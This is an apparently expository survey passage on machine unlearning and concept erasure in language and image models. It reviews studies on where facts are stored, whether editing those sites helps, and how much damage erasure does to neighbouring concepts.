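In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) agree that tracing is a poor guide to editing, but argue that another way of locating facts works well. In their account, a model recalls an athlete's sport in two stages. Early MLP blocks look up the fact and add "basketball" to the vector for the athlete's name. Later attention heads and MLP blocks extract it by moving it to the end of the prompt and turning it into an answer.

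Causal tracing and related methods score a component by its effect on the output. Guo and colleagues suspected that such methods tend to select the extraction components. Editing these would block one route from the fact to an answer, but the model could still use the fact to answer questions in a different format. Editing the lookup blocks would stop the fact from entering the running sum.

To find the lookup blocks for 1,567 athletes in three sports, the researchers trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. Accuracy rose steeply over layers 2 to 7 in the language model Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, so they took the MLP blocks in those layers as the lookup blocks. The rise in accuracy is a better guide to where lookup happens than the level, because once a layer has added the sport to the running sum, a probe can usually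 read it from later layers too. Some attention heads after layer 2 also seemed to contribute, but the researchers left them out because earlier work had attributed lookup mainly to MLP blocks.

This wouldn't work for CounterFact, which has too many different answers to train such probes. Guo and colleagues instead used path patching, which corrupts only the connection between two chosen components:

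1. Corrupt the direct connection from each component to the output, and measure the change in the gap between the model's scores for the right answer and a wrong one. Components with a large effect belong to the extraction stage.
2. Corrupt the connection from each MLP block to those extraction components. Blocks that change the gap by more than 0.02 are the lookup blocks.

They then fine-tuned only the chosen components. Most of the location methods they compared selected the same number of weights. In one experiment, the model had to forget the sport of every basketball player in the dataset. The table shows how often it still gave the right sport, as a percentage.

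| Components trained | Original prompt format | Multiple-choice format |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLP blocks | 0.2 | 11.0 |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 |
| Chosen by attribution patching, a faster approximation | 0.0 | 76.7 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 |
| All MLP blocks | 0.0 | 27.9 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 |

After training the components chosen by attribution patching, the model never gave the right sport in the original format but still chose it 77% of the time in multiple-choice questions. Training the lookup blocks worked about as well in the original format and much better on multiple-choice questions. Training the whole model came second on those questions, 9 points behind the lookup blocks. Compared with training the whole model, training the lookup blocks helped much less than training the components chosen by attribution patching hurt.

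Guo and colleagues also tested whether forgotten facts would come back. They edited the model to give 16 or 64 athletes a false sport, retrained it on the true sports of half of them, and tested it on the other half. Up to 63% of the forgotten facts returned when the edited components had been chosen by causal tracing, compared with about 20% when the lookup blocks had been edited. Guessing among three sports would give about 33%, so at 20% the model was probably still giving many of its new, false answers.

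But training the whole model, all MLP blocks or random components gave results competitive with training the lookup blocks. On CounterFact, no more than 7% of the facts returned whichever components were trained, so the test couldn't distinguish between the choices. The difference between 20% and 63% therefore comes from one task with three possible answers, and is mainly between lookup and tracing.

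Guo and colleagues also used probes on the edited models. After edits guided by tracing, probes could recover the true sport almost perfectly from early layers. The sport was hardest to recover after edits to the lookup blocks. This is partly expected, since the team had chosen those blocks because the sport became readable there. The multiple-choice results are stronger evidence because they don't depend on probes.

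Their explanation for the failure of tracing fits attribution patching better than causal tracing. For one set of CounterFact edits, attribution patching selected 60% of the weights in the extraction MLP blocks and 9% of those in the lookup blocks. Causal tracing selected 30% of the extraction weights and 36% of the lookup weights, so it did not clearly favor extraction.

The findings are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues. Guo and colleagues also found that the choice of components made little difference on the prompt format used for editing, but it mattered when the format changed. Hase and colleagues did test reworded prompts, but these kept the subject's name and were still sentences to complete, so they were less demanding than multiple-choice questions.

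### Unlearning at a site fixed in advance

Nobody knows for certain where a fact sits in an ordinary model, so when unlearning at a supposed site fails, either the site was wrong or knowing it doesn't help. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) began by demonstrating such a failure. They had two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, unlearn 10% of a set of 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors. Three published localization methods each picked the 10% of value vectors (the rows of an MLP block's second matrix) that seemed most relevant. On both models, unlearning with NPO worked better on a random 10% of value vectors than on any of these selections.

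They then made a model in which they knew the right site:

1. Fine-tune a model on the facts to keep, using all its weights. The result is the reference model, which has never seen the facts to forget.
2. Choose 10% of the value vectors at random, and train the model on the facts to forget while changing only those vectors.
3. Make the model unlearn these facts by changing only the same vectors (the "oracle" condition), or by changing only a different random 10% (the "random" condition).

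Unlearning usually also removes some knowledge the model should keep, and a method can look good because the experimenter stopped it at a favorable moment. Lee and colleagues therefore compared the full trade-off between forgetting and retention. They measured how much of an answer's beginning the model needed to complete the rest. They mixed the weights from before and after unlearning in different proportions to produce a series of models, plotted forgetting against retention, and took the area under the curve, with a larger area being better.

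| Unlearning method | Llama, random | Llama, oracle | OLMo, random | OLMo, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.605 |
| NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| DPO (trains the model to prefer "I don't know") | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.437 | 0.439 |

The oracle came out ahead in four of the eight comparisons. Lee and colleagues also compared how well each model had forgotten once its general usefulness had fallen to 95% of the original level. Every p-value on both measures was above 0.3. With only five runs per condition, this doesn't prove that the two sites are equally good, and the second measure was noisy enough to hide a modest benefit. A large benefit on the first measure is unlikely, though, because the areas under the curve are so close.

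These unlearning methods mostly work from the model's final output and don't specify what each layer should compute, so the oracle may have had an advantage that they couldn't exploit. To check, Lee and colleagues trained each MLP block to reproduce the output of the same block in the reference model. Changing the random vectors reproduced those outputs about as well as changing the vectors that had learned the facts.

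An MLP block adds up value vectors scaled by their scores, so a change to one vector can cancel a fact held in another. Suppose training added 0.6 to value vector $A$ in the direction of the answer "Seattle", and the test question gives $A$ a score of 1 and another vector, $B$, a score of 0.5. Changing $B$ by −1.2 in that direction cancels the fact, because $1 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times (-1.2) = 0$. The output is now what it would be if the model had never learned the fact, but $A$ hasn't changed. If a differently phrased question gives $A$ a score of 1 but $B$ only 0.1, the output still contains 0.48 of the original 0.6.

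### Planting personal details in chosen weights

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, also fixed the location in advance but came to a more favorable view of localization. They used 1,200 invented people with details such as email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's license numbers. They split the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights, excluding the last two layers and a few other parts.

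They then continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. Ordinary text could change any weight, but text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group. When each group had 1% or 2% of the weights, the models did not memorize the details well enough to be useful. The details to be forgotten could come from three of the groups, and those of the other three were to be kept.

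The main new measurement is how precisely an unlearning method hits the planted weights. It is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the planted set gets a higher score for change than a randomly chosen weight from outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Boglioni and colleagues tried several ways of scoring change and gave each method its best result. They tested three existing methods:

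- *SimNPO* is a simplified version of NPO that trains the model without a reference model.
- *AlphaEdit* descends from ROME and restricts its edits to directions that should leave other facts unchanged.
- *MemFlex* uses gradients to select the parts of the model where the facts to forget and the facts to keep pull the weights in different directions.

For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO scored 0.515 and the other two scored 0.500. No existing method scored above 0.516 on any detail in either model. An oracle that could change only the planted weights scored 0.915. The design largely guarantees this high score, so the oracle's behaviour is more interesting than its score.

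SimNPO made the model forget well despite localizing its changes poorly. When asked for the email addresses it should have forgotten, the smaller model still produced 17.7% of the correct tokens after SimNPO, compared with 1.6% for the oracle, 36.8% for MemFlex and 63.2% for AlphaEdit. A model can therefore stop giving an answer even when little of the change is concentrated in the weights that learned it.

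Boglioni and colleagues next tried to recover the details. They trained each model to answer questions about other people, whose details it had memorized but had not been made to forget. They then asked for each forgotten email address up to 200 times and counted the people whose address leaked at least once. The oracle leaked the fewest, followed by SimNPO, while AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many.

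This attack reuses a training procedure that changes only the last two layers, where nobody had planted anything, and it gives the model none of the forgotten details. So when an address reappears, it must still have been present in the network in some form, and the new training must have made it easier to extract. A later section covers what a concept's return after further training can show.

### Why both results can hold

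Lee and colleagues found no benefit from knowing the site, while Boglioni and colleagues found a considerable one, but the experiments measured different things. Lee and colleagues measured how much other knowledge a model loses as it forgets, and did not try to recover the forgotten facts. In the example with vectors $A$ and $B$, cancelling the fact through $B$ can do well on their test even though the fact remains in $A$. Further training might then weaken the cancellation and bring the fact back, whereas changing $A$ itself would leave less to recover. So the random condition might have leaked more than the oracle if Lee and colleagues had tested for recovery.

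The comparisons also have different controls. Lee and colleagues applied the same objective at both sites, so any difference would have come from the site. For their oracle, Boglioni and colleagues used Gradient Difference, which makes the facts to forget less likely while training the model on the facts to keep. They compared the oracle with methods that had other objectives and settings, but not with Gradient Difference on a random set of weights of the same size. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the oracle's success came from its location.

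For example, when used to make the 7B model forget email addresses, SimNPO lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 28.8 points, whereas the oracle lowered it by 1.5. Both the location and the objective may contribute to this gap.

Part of this difference is in how training uses retained data. Lee and colleagues used objectives that train only on what the model should forget, while Boglioni and colleagues trained their oracle on what it should keep as well. Their version of SimNPO also trained on both, but in the smaller model it gave retained data only 1/300 as much weight as forgotten data, compared with 1/5 for the oracle.

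Restricting unlearning to the known site also protected the knowledge to keep better in LACUNA than in Lee and colleagues' experiment. Lee and colleagues had trained the facts to keep into all the weights, including those that later learned the facts to forget, so unlearning restricted to those weights could still damage the facts to keep. In LACUNA, the people to forget and the people to keep had separate weights, so the oracle could not directly overwrite the weights assigned to the latter.

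Even in LACUNA, the oracle did not always do better than the other methods. For phone numbers and driver's license numbers, SimNPO resisted the resurfacing attack as well as the oracle did. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the 7B model, for reasons that Boglioni and colleagues leave open. The details that SimNPO and the oracle did leak tended to belong to the same people, so some details may be harder to remove than others. This overlap is weak evidence, though, because few details leaked with either method.

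The test was also easier than some real requests. Boglioni and colleagues always had the model forget one kind of detail, such as email addresses, and keep another, because some methods did badly when the details to forget and the details to keep were of the same kind. A company that has to delete one customer's address while keeping everyone else's would face the harder task.

### From planted to natural knowledge

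Planting knowledge restricts where training can store it, but ordinary training has no such restriction. A model could spread a fact over many layers, store it several times, or build it from parts that also serve other facts. Lee and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings generalize to models trained without the restriction. Boglioni and colleagues accept that memories in ordinary models may not be very localized. They suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights during training, which the section on safety claims discusses.

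Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence about knowledge that models learned through ordinary training. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, they identified single vectors in the weights of two language models that encode concrete concepts, and built a benchmark from hundreds of them. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their effect while the model was running. Deleting the vectors directly removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to prompts designed to bring it back.

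This agrees with LACUNA that methods can suppress knowledge without changing the weights that hold it, and that targeting those weights can help. But the benchmark includes only concepts for which the researchers found a suitable vector, so it can't show how common such concepts are or what to do about a concept that has no vector of its own.

Even an accurate map of a natural model describes it only as it was before unlearning began. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B on a range of tasks and repeatedly measured how much each connection between components affected the output. The important connections changed considerably during training, even for a task on which the model was already over 85% accurate at the start.

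The changes were much larger in attention than in MLP blocks. The researchers think this is why restricting training to a mapped site has seemed to work for editing and unlearning facts, which depend mostly on MLP blocks. For a skill that depends on attention, freezing everything outside the original site may keep the model from shifting to the components it would otherwise use.

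## What damage to neighbouring concepts shows

When a researcher erases "horse" from an image generator and the donkeys disappear too, it is tempting to conclude that the network had no separate place for horses. Written out, the argument is:

1. If a concept is localized, an experimenter can remove it and leave other concepts intact.
2. An experimenter removed "horse", and the model got worse at drawing donkeys.
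3. Therefore "horse" was not localized.

Damage to neighbouring concepts bears only on editable localization, which is whether a concept can be removed without harming others. Suppose the same ten neurons carry both "horse" and "donkey". If a probe can read "horse" from them perfectly, "horse" is localized there representationally, and if deleting them stops the model from drawing horses, it is also localized there causally. Both claims would hold even though deleting the neurons would also make the model worse at drawing donkeys.

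Even then, editable localization requires only that at least one edit can remove the horse concept without damaging the donkey concept. The experiment shows that one particular edit failed to do this. To refute the claim, a researcher would have to show that every edit that removes the horse concept also damages the donkey concept.

### Two overlapping directions

Let "horse" be the unit vector $(1, 0)$ and "donkey" the unit vector $(0.6, 0.8)$, so their cosine similarity is 0.6. Deleting everything along the horse direction turns the donkey vector into $(0, 0.8)$, which has 0.8 of the original length and points in a somewhat different direction.

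Deleting the direction $(0.8, -0.6)$ instead, which is perpendicular to the donkey vector, leaves the donkey unchanged. The horse vector becomes $(0.36, 0.48)$, which is 0.6 times the donkey vector. Within this plane, later layers can no longer distinguish a horse from a weakly represented donkey, so the deletion has removed everything specific to horses but kept what they share with donkeys.

The two edits act on the same pair of vectors, but only one damages the concept "donkey". The overlap makes damage unavoidable here only if the experimenter also removes the part the vectors share. Whether that is necessary depends on the test for "horse". A test that responds to any four-legged animal with a mane may still detect horses after the edit that leaves the shared part in place.

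Protecting more neighbours makes this harder. If we add "zebra" at $(0.6, -0.8)$, the horse vector is a weighted sum of the donkey and zebra vectors, so any deletion that spares both donkeys and zebras also spares horses. A conditional edit could still work despite the overlapping directions, for example one that acts only when an activation is closer to "horse" than to either neighbour. Such an edit fails only if horse and donkey prompts produce activations that it cannot distinguish.

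### How much damage researchers find

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* contains a test with 79 everyday objects, each requested alone and in 63 combinations of size, colour and material. Before "cup" was erased from Stable Diffusion, a classifier recognized a cup in 92% of the images whose prompts asked for one. After each of four methods had erased it, the classifier recognized a cup in only 8% to 10%. Recognition of wine glasses, which the methods should not have affected, also fell, from 91% to between 41% and 47%.

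Across all the erased objects and six methods, accuracy on the concepts to keep fell from about 92% to between 53% and 68%, and concepts closer to the target lost more accuracy. These averages cover nearly everything else in the dataset, including giraffes and toothbrushes when the target was "cup", so the damage must have reached far beyond the neighbours. Some of the damage was to attributes. When a prompt asked for two objects and described the target's colour, size or material, the other object took on that attribute in 52% to 61% of images, up from 35% before erasure. With "bench" erased, for instance, a prompt for a "wooden" bench and a bird produced a wooden bird.

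Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, compared thirteen methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They erased "dog", "bear", "horse", "cat" and "castle" one at a time, then used CLIP, a network that matches images to text, to label each new image with one of 65 concepts. The table gives averages over the five targets for seven of the methods. "Erased" is the share of images that CLIP did not label as the target when the prompt named it. The other columns compare accuracy after the edit with accuracy before it, as a percentage.

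| Method | Target erased | Neighbours kept | Unrelated concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6 | 88.6 | 99.3 |
| ESD | 80.7 | 80.6 | 97.0 |
| TRUST | 94.2 | 76.4 | 98.0 |
| CPE | 99.6 | 71.9 | 99.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 71.5 | 99.4 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 56.1 | 93.5 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 18.0 | 70.8 |

TRUST and CPE were designed to spare other concepts, while AdvUnlearn and STEREO also train against prompts that might bring the target concept back. None of the thirteen methods averaged both above 90% on erasure and above 80% on neighbours. Most of them barely affected unrelated concepts, so the damage was concentrated in concepts near the target.

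This is hard to reconcile with the wide damage reported in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, which also tested UCE, RECE, ESD and AdvUnlearn. The prompts may explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues checked only three unrelated concepts per target, such as a cactus or a melon, whereas *Side Effects* includes prompts like "small red wooden giraffe". An edited model may still be able to draw a giraffe but no longer be able to combine it with three attributes.

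*From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (2026) measures how erasing a concept damages 24 others, eight each from near, middle and far. Erasing an object mostly harmed near concepts, but erasing an artist's style spread the harm more widely. A test restricted to obvious neighbours is therefore likely to miss some of the damage from erasing a style.

In one experiment on SDXL, Novello and Tonello's erasure method, SPACE, damaged a neighbouring style more than its target. After SPACE erased Van Gogh's style, a classifier recognized Van Gogh in 72% of the images prompted for his style and Picasso in 58% of those prompted for his, down from 100% for both. Erasing Van Gogh and Monet together removed slightly more of Van Gogh but left Picasso at 92%, so removing Van Gogh didn't require the larger loss of Picasso.

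### The entanglement coefficient

Wang and colleagues argue that some damage is unavoidable, whatever the method, and they try to prove this with a theorem. The argument from damage depends on this claim.

They represent each prompt by one activation vector, taken from a cross-attention layer halfway through denoising and averaged over the image. The region of "horse" is the set of activations from all prompts that produce a picture of a horse. They widen each region by a distance $\rho$ and define the entanglement coefficient as the share of the target's region that other concepts also occupy:

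$$\kappa = \frac{\mathrm{vol}\,(R_{\text{horse}} \cap R_{\text{others}})}{\mathrm{vol}\,(R_{\text{horse}})}.$$

Nobody can compute these volumes directly, so $\kappa$ is estimated from 50 prompts per concept. The estimate is the fraction of horse activations that lie within a set distance of at least one activation from a neighbouring concept. That distance is the median distance between two horse activations. The neighbouring concepts are chosen from ten candidates as those whose average activations are nearest to the average horse activation.

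| Target | Estimated κ | Neighbours kept by STEREO (%) | Neighbours tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 32.0 | fortress, palace, citadel, keep, manor, cathedral |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.6 | kitten, lynx, leopard, tiger, cheetah |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.7 | pony, mare, donkey, stallion, foal, zebra, mule |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.8 | grizzly, panda, polar bear, koala, cub |
| Dog | 0.89 | 1.8 | puppy, labrador, husky, beagle, retriever |

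The ordering is perfect, but the last column makes it hard to interpret. All five neighbours of "dog" are dogs. A model that drew no dogs would score close to zero on them, and many people would say that the erasure had worked. Most neighbours of "castle", by contrast, are other kinds of building. The fall from 32% to 2% therefore mixes harm to other concepts with the removal of the target's own members.

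The same problem can make a weak erasure look precise. When Wang and colleagues later added "snake", ESD achieved 98% erasure and kept 81% of neighbours. All seven neighbours were snakes, including the cobra and the python, so the model no longer drew a snake when asked for a "snake" but could still draw most kinds of snake by name.

The choice of neighbours also affects $\kappa$. Mares alone cover 78% of the horse activations, while donkeys cover 41%, zebras 30% and mules 22%. If we leave out the animals that are horses, $\kappa$ for "horse" could be anywhere from 0.41 to 0.81, depending on how much the other three overlap.

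### The theorem and its proof

The theorem relates three quantities. After the edit, no prompt may produce the target with a probability above $\varepsilon$. The average distance by which the edit moves the activations of non-target prompts must stay below $\gamma$. The constant $L$ limits how fast the probability of drawing a concept can change as activations move: moving an activation by a distance $x$ changes the probability by at most $Lx$. The theorem states that

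$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa(1-\varepsilon)}{L}.$$

If $\kappa$ is above zero, then $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ can't both be zero, so perfect erasure and perfect preservation exclude each other. The proof goes like this:

1. Take a prompt that produced a horse with certainty before the edit. Afterwards it does so with probability at most $\varepsilon$, so the probability has dropped by at least $1-\varepsilon$. By the definition of $L$, the edit must have moved the activation by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$.
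2. Other concepts share a fraction $\kappa$ of the horse region. Assume that at least the same fraction of non-target prompts have activations in the shared part, and that the edit moves these activations by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$ too.
3. Averaged over all non-target prompts, the movement is then at least $\kappa(1-\varepsilon)/L$.

### What the proof assumes

The assumption that the edit moves the shared activations already contains much of the conclusion. A donkey prompt whose activation lies in the shared part has almost no chance of producing a horse, either before or after the edit. The reasoning about horse prompts relies on a large drop in that chance, so it gives no reason to expect the donkey prompt's activation to move.

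In the proof, a neighbour's prompts are displaced too, because Wang and colleagues assume that a successful edit displaces every prompt whose activation falls in the horse region. They then extend this to everything within $\rho$ of the region. An edit that used a signal elsewhere in the network to recognize donkey prompts and leave them unchanged would violate the assumption. The proof therefore can't settle whether such an edit exists, which is the question at issue.

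Wang and colleagues checked the assumption on six methods that erased "horse". TRUST, for example, moved activations by an average of 15.8 for horse, 8.8 for neighbouring concepts and 3.1 for unrelated ones. This is good evidence that these six methods disturb neighbouring concepts, but it doesn't show that any erasure method must.

The assumption about $L$ also weakens the proof. If one prompt always produces a horse and another never does, their activations must be at least $1/L$ apart. Wang and colleagues measured $L$ at about 0.174 from variations in prompts, so that distance is about 5.7. Reducing horses to 5% requires moving an activation only 5.5. A donkey prompt that never produces a horse must therefore be at least as far from any horse activation as the edit has to move that activation, and the regions can overlap only because the definition widens them.

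A further gap separates $\gamma$ from damage. It measures how far activations move, while damage means that the model can no longer draw donkeys. The constant $L$ caps how much harm a given movement can do but doesn't guarantee any harm at all. In the experiments, the two often come apart:

| Edit | Average movement of neighbours' activations | Neighbours kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| STEREO, castle | 75.9 | 32.0 |
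| ESD, castle | 128.4 | 83.0 |
| ESD, dog | 235.4 | 93.5 |
| STEREO, dog | 257.0 | 1.8 |

For "castle", STEREO moved the neighbouring concepts less than ESD did but damaged them much more. For "dog", the two methods moved the neighbours by similar distances, but one preserved nearly all of them and the other almost none.

In a numerical test, Wang and colleagues also inserted STEREO's measured movements into the formula and solved for $L$. They got nearly the same value for all five targets, between 0.0032 and 0.0035. Because they chose $L$ to make the bound match the data, this tests whether movement is proportional to $\kappa$, not whether the bound holds, though four of the five targets have almost the same $\kappa$. For the four other methods, the fitted values varied by 24% to 57%.

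The agreement also depends on combining measurements from two layers. Wang and colleagues took $\kappa$ from the middle of the denoiser but measured movement in a later layer. In that later layer, they estimated $\kappa$ at 0.39 for "castle" and 0.36 for "cat". With those values, the same formula gives an $L$ of 0.0050 for "castle" and 0.0015 for "cat", more than a threefold difference.

The coefficient also changes during denoising. For "castle" it is 0.77 at step 10 of 50, about the same as for the animals, but 0.27 at step 25 and 0.20 at step 40. Wang and colleagues rely on the ranking of the concepts, which is fairly stable across layers and steps. They suggest using $\kappa$ before an edit to predict which concepts a method can erase cleanly. Their evidence is that on Stable Diffusion 1.4, no method passed both 90% erasure and 80% preservation for any target with a $\kappa$ of 0.52 or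 more.

The paper's own results on SDXL show that this limit doesn't carry over to other models. On SDXL, ESD erased "cat" at 99% and kept 91% of its neighbours ($\kappa$ = 0.65), and erased "castle" at 91% and kept 85% ($\kappa$ = 0.72). On FLUX, which has no comparable layer for estimating $\kappa$, ESD kept only 36% to 41% of neighbours. Erasing a concept does tend to damage others close to it in the model, and $\kappa$ may be a useful warning of this, but the theorem doesn't establish that every possible edit would harm them.

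### Finer instruments do less damage

At a given strength of erasure, changing the erasure tool often makes a large difference to how much neighbouring concepts are damaged. It should make little difference if the damage came mainly from how the network arranges its concepts.

Some of the damage can come from an intervention's strength alone. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers pushed an image model's activations along a direction chosen for "cat". On prompts for trucks, an equally strong push in a random direction damaged the truck just as much, so the damage to trucks is not evidence of where the model represents cats. On prompts for dogs, only the cat direction removed the dog, usually replacing it with a cat. This result is more informative, but the researchers had built the direction by contrasting cats with dogs, so some of the effect on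 dogs was to be expected.

Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, present a method that follows the logic of the two-vector example. An earlier method, AdaVD, subtracts the target's direction $t$ from the value vectors in cross-attention whenever a prompt resembles the target. Their method, CARE, first collects the value vectors of $M$ concepts to keep as the rows of a matrix $B$, and then subtracts along

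$$d = \left(\tfrac{1}{M}B^\top B + \lambda I\right)^{-1} t.$$

The inverse shrinks the parts of $t$ shared with the kept concepts. A large $\lambda$ leaves the original direction nearly unchanged, and a smaller one protects the kept concepts more. If "donkey" is the only kept concept, a $\lambda$ close to zero yields the direction $(0.8, -0.6)$ from the example. With $\lambda = 0.5$, deleting the resulting direction leaves the donkey with 97% of its length and the horse with 39%.

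Upman and colleagues tested CARE by erasing Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4. MACE, AdaVD and CARE all lowered the match between the images and the name "Snoopy" from 28.5 to about 20. The images of Mickey Mouse drifted much further under MACE, which scored 118.0, than under AdaVD (5.7) or CARE (4.4). Removing Snoopy therefore doesn't require as much damage to Mickey as MACE caused.

CARE erased Mickey less thoroughly than AdaVD did when both characters had to be erased at once. Mickey's match score fell from 26.6 to 22.6 under CARE and to 19.9 under AdaVD. Protecting what the kept concepts share may have protected part of Mickey too.

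Dog breeds are a harder test. They are also a fairer one than "dog" against "labrador", because no breed is an instance of another. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that searches a large list of concepts for the target's neighbours. The method weakens the target's directions in the cross-attention matrices and adds back directions used for the neighbours. It then sets activations to zero in the parts of the image where traces of the target remain.

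In one experiment, researchers erased the Bluetick, a hunting dog, from an image model and measured how often the model still drew other breeds recognizably. MACE, UCE, RECE and a new method all removed the Bluetick completely, but accuracy on the other breeds was 45.6% after MACE, 56.7% after UCE, 73.3% after RECE and 75.9% after the new method. So at least 30 points of the damage came from how MACE erases the concept and not from any necessary link between the breeds.

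The new method still lost about a quarter of the other breeds. For another target, the Chesapeake Bay retriever, it kept 79.1% of the other breeds but left the target recognizable in 16% of images. RECE kept 61.5% and removed the target completely, so some of the new method's advantage on this target may come from erasing less. Comparing two methods properly requires holding the strength of erasure fixed.

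### A finer instrument for language models

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, come closer to such a comparison. Their method, PISCES, edits the value vectors of the MLP blocks in units smaller than a whole vector:

1. Use a sparse autoencoder to split every value vector into features.
2. Find the features that raise or lower the probability of words related to the concept, such as words from Harry Potter, and check them by hand.
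3. In the value vectors where these features are strong, replace them with negative amounts.
4. Rebuild the vectors and put them back into the model.

They erased eleven concepts from two models and asked open-ended questions about each concept and about similar subjects. For Harry Potter, the similar subjects included *The Lord of the Rings* and Marvel. They tried 100 settings of each method and used the best. The table gives accuracy after erasure as a percentage of the original. MEMIT and AlphaEdit are related to ROME, and ELM trains a small weight update based on the model's output probabilities.

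| Method | Gemma 2 2B, erased concept | Gemma 2 2B, similar subjects | Llama 3.1 8B, erased concept | Llama 3.1 8B, similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 24.5 | 58.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 73.6 | 77.2 |
| ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 21.2 | 71.1 |
| RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 8.3 | 86.7 |
| PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 7.7 | 87.6 |

In Gemma, PISCES and ELM erased the concepts almost equally well, but PISCES kept 84% of the accuracy on similar subjects and ELM only 54%. Someone using only ELM might have concluded that Harry Potter was inseparable from other fantasy. In Llama, PISCES and RMU were too close to tell apart, given margins of error of about five points. The finer unit therefore helped much more in Gemma than in Llama.

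PISCES's lower damage to neighbouring concepts doesn't seem to come from erasing the target less thoroughly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained the edited models further on text about the erased concept, with the answers to the test questions removed. In Gemma, accuracy on the concept returned to 51.5% of its original level after PISCES, compared with 85.4% after ELM. In Llama, it returned to 65.4% after PISCES and to at least 93% after each of the other methods.

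PISCES worked best on concepts such as golf and baseball, which had their own clear features in the autoencoder. It did worse on uranium, which had no clear features of its own. This poor result is weak evidence about the network, because the network may have spread its knowledge of uranium over features with other uses, or the autoencoder may have missed a uranium direction that was there.

An edit that erased the concept of a horse without damaging any neighbouring concept would refute the argument from damage, which is that no such edit exists. But it wouldn't show where the network stores the concept, since an edit can also work by blocking a concept on its way to the output.

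### Lesions in brains and microprocessors

Neuropsychologists have drawn conclusions from brain damage since the nineteenth century. If a patient loses one ability and keeps another, the lost ability may just be more difficult, so they look for a double dissociation, in which a second patient shows the reverse pattern. When patients lose two abilities together, the evidence for a shared system is weaker, because a stroke can destroy two separate systems that lie side by side. Similarly, if erasing "horse" from a network also removes "donkey", that is weaker evidence that the two concepts are entangled.

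A double dissociation in an image generator would require two edits of similar strength, one that removes horses and keeps donkeys and one that removes donkeys and keeps horses. This would refute the claim that the two concepts can't be separated, but it wouldn't show that each is stored in its own place.

In *Neuropsychological Inference with an Interactive Brain*, Martha Farah (1994) criticizes what she calls the locality assumption, that damage to one component leaves the others working as before. One of her examples is a small neural network with some units for what things look like and others for what they do. Damaging the visual units mostly harmed knowledge of living things, and damaging the functional units mostly harmed knowledge of man-made objects. The network showed a double dissociation between living and man-made things even though it had no separate store for either.

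Damage to the visual units also made the network worse at retrieving the functions of living things, because the functional units, though intact, depended on support from the visual ones. An edit to an image generator could similarly worsen its images of donkeys by changing the input to undamaged weights it uses to draw them.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied lesion methods to a device engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 processor used in early video game consoles. They disabled the transistors one at a time in a simulation and checked whether the processor could still run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. But each transistor performs a small operation that many programs could use, so it would be wrong to infer, as lesion studies usually do, that the processor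 has Donkey Kong transistors. Some transistors looked specific to one game because Jonas and Kording tested only three.

Tests of erasure have the same weakness, since an edit may spare every neighbouring concept on the test list and still damage one that isn't on it. This risk is greater for artists' styles, where the damage is less concentrated among obvious neighbours.

Researchers who edit neural networks have an advantage over neuropsychologists, because they can copy the undamaged model and try thousands of lesions on it. They can fix how completely the target must disappear, search for the edit that harms its neighbours least, and see whether the remaining harm levels off as methods improve. For the Bluetick, the loss among other breeds was 27% with RECE, a 2024 method, and 24% with Shi and colleagues' 2026 method. This small improvement could mean that the damage is nearing its minimum,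 but two methods are too few to tell.

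## Which related knowledge should change when a fact or concept is removed

A change to other knowledge counts as damage only if it should not have happened. If erasing "horse" also ruins a model's knowledge of donkeys, that is clearly damage. It is harder to judge whether knowledge of centaurs or saddles should change, or whether a tower's country should change when an edit changes the tower's location. The answer depends on how the other knowledge relates to the target.

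When an edit changes a fact, the facts that follow from it should change too. If an edit changes the Space Needle's city to Paris, its country should become France, and the edit fails if the country stays the same. When the city is removed instead, the model can consistently keep the country, because the United States has many cities. But it can't consistently keep a set of facts that together imply the city, such as that the tower was built for the 1962 World's Fair and that Seattle hosted the fair.

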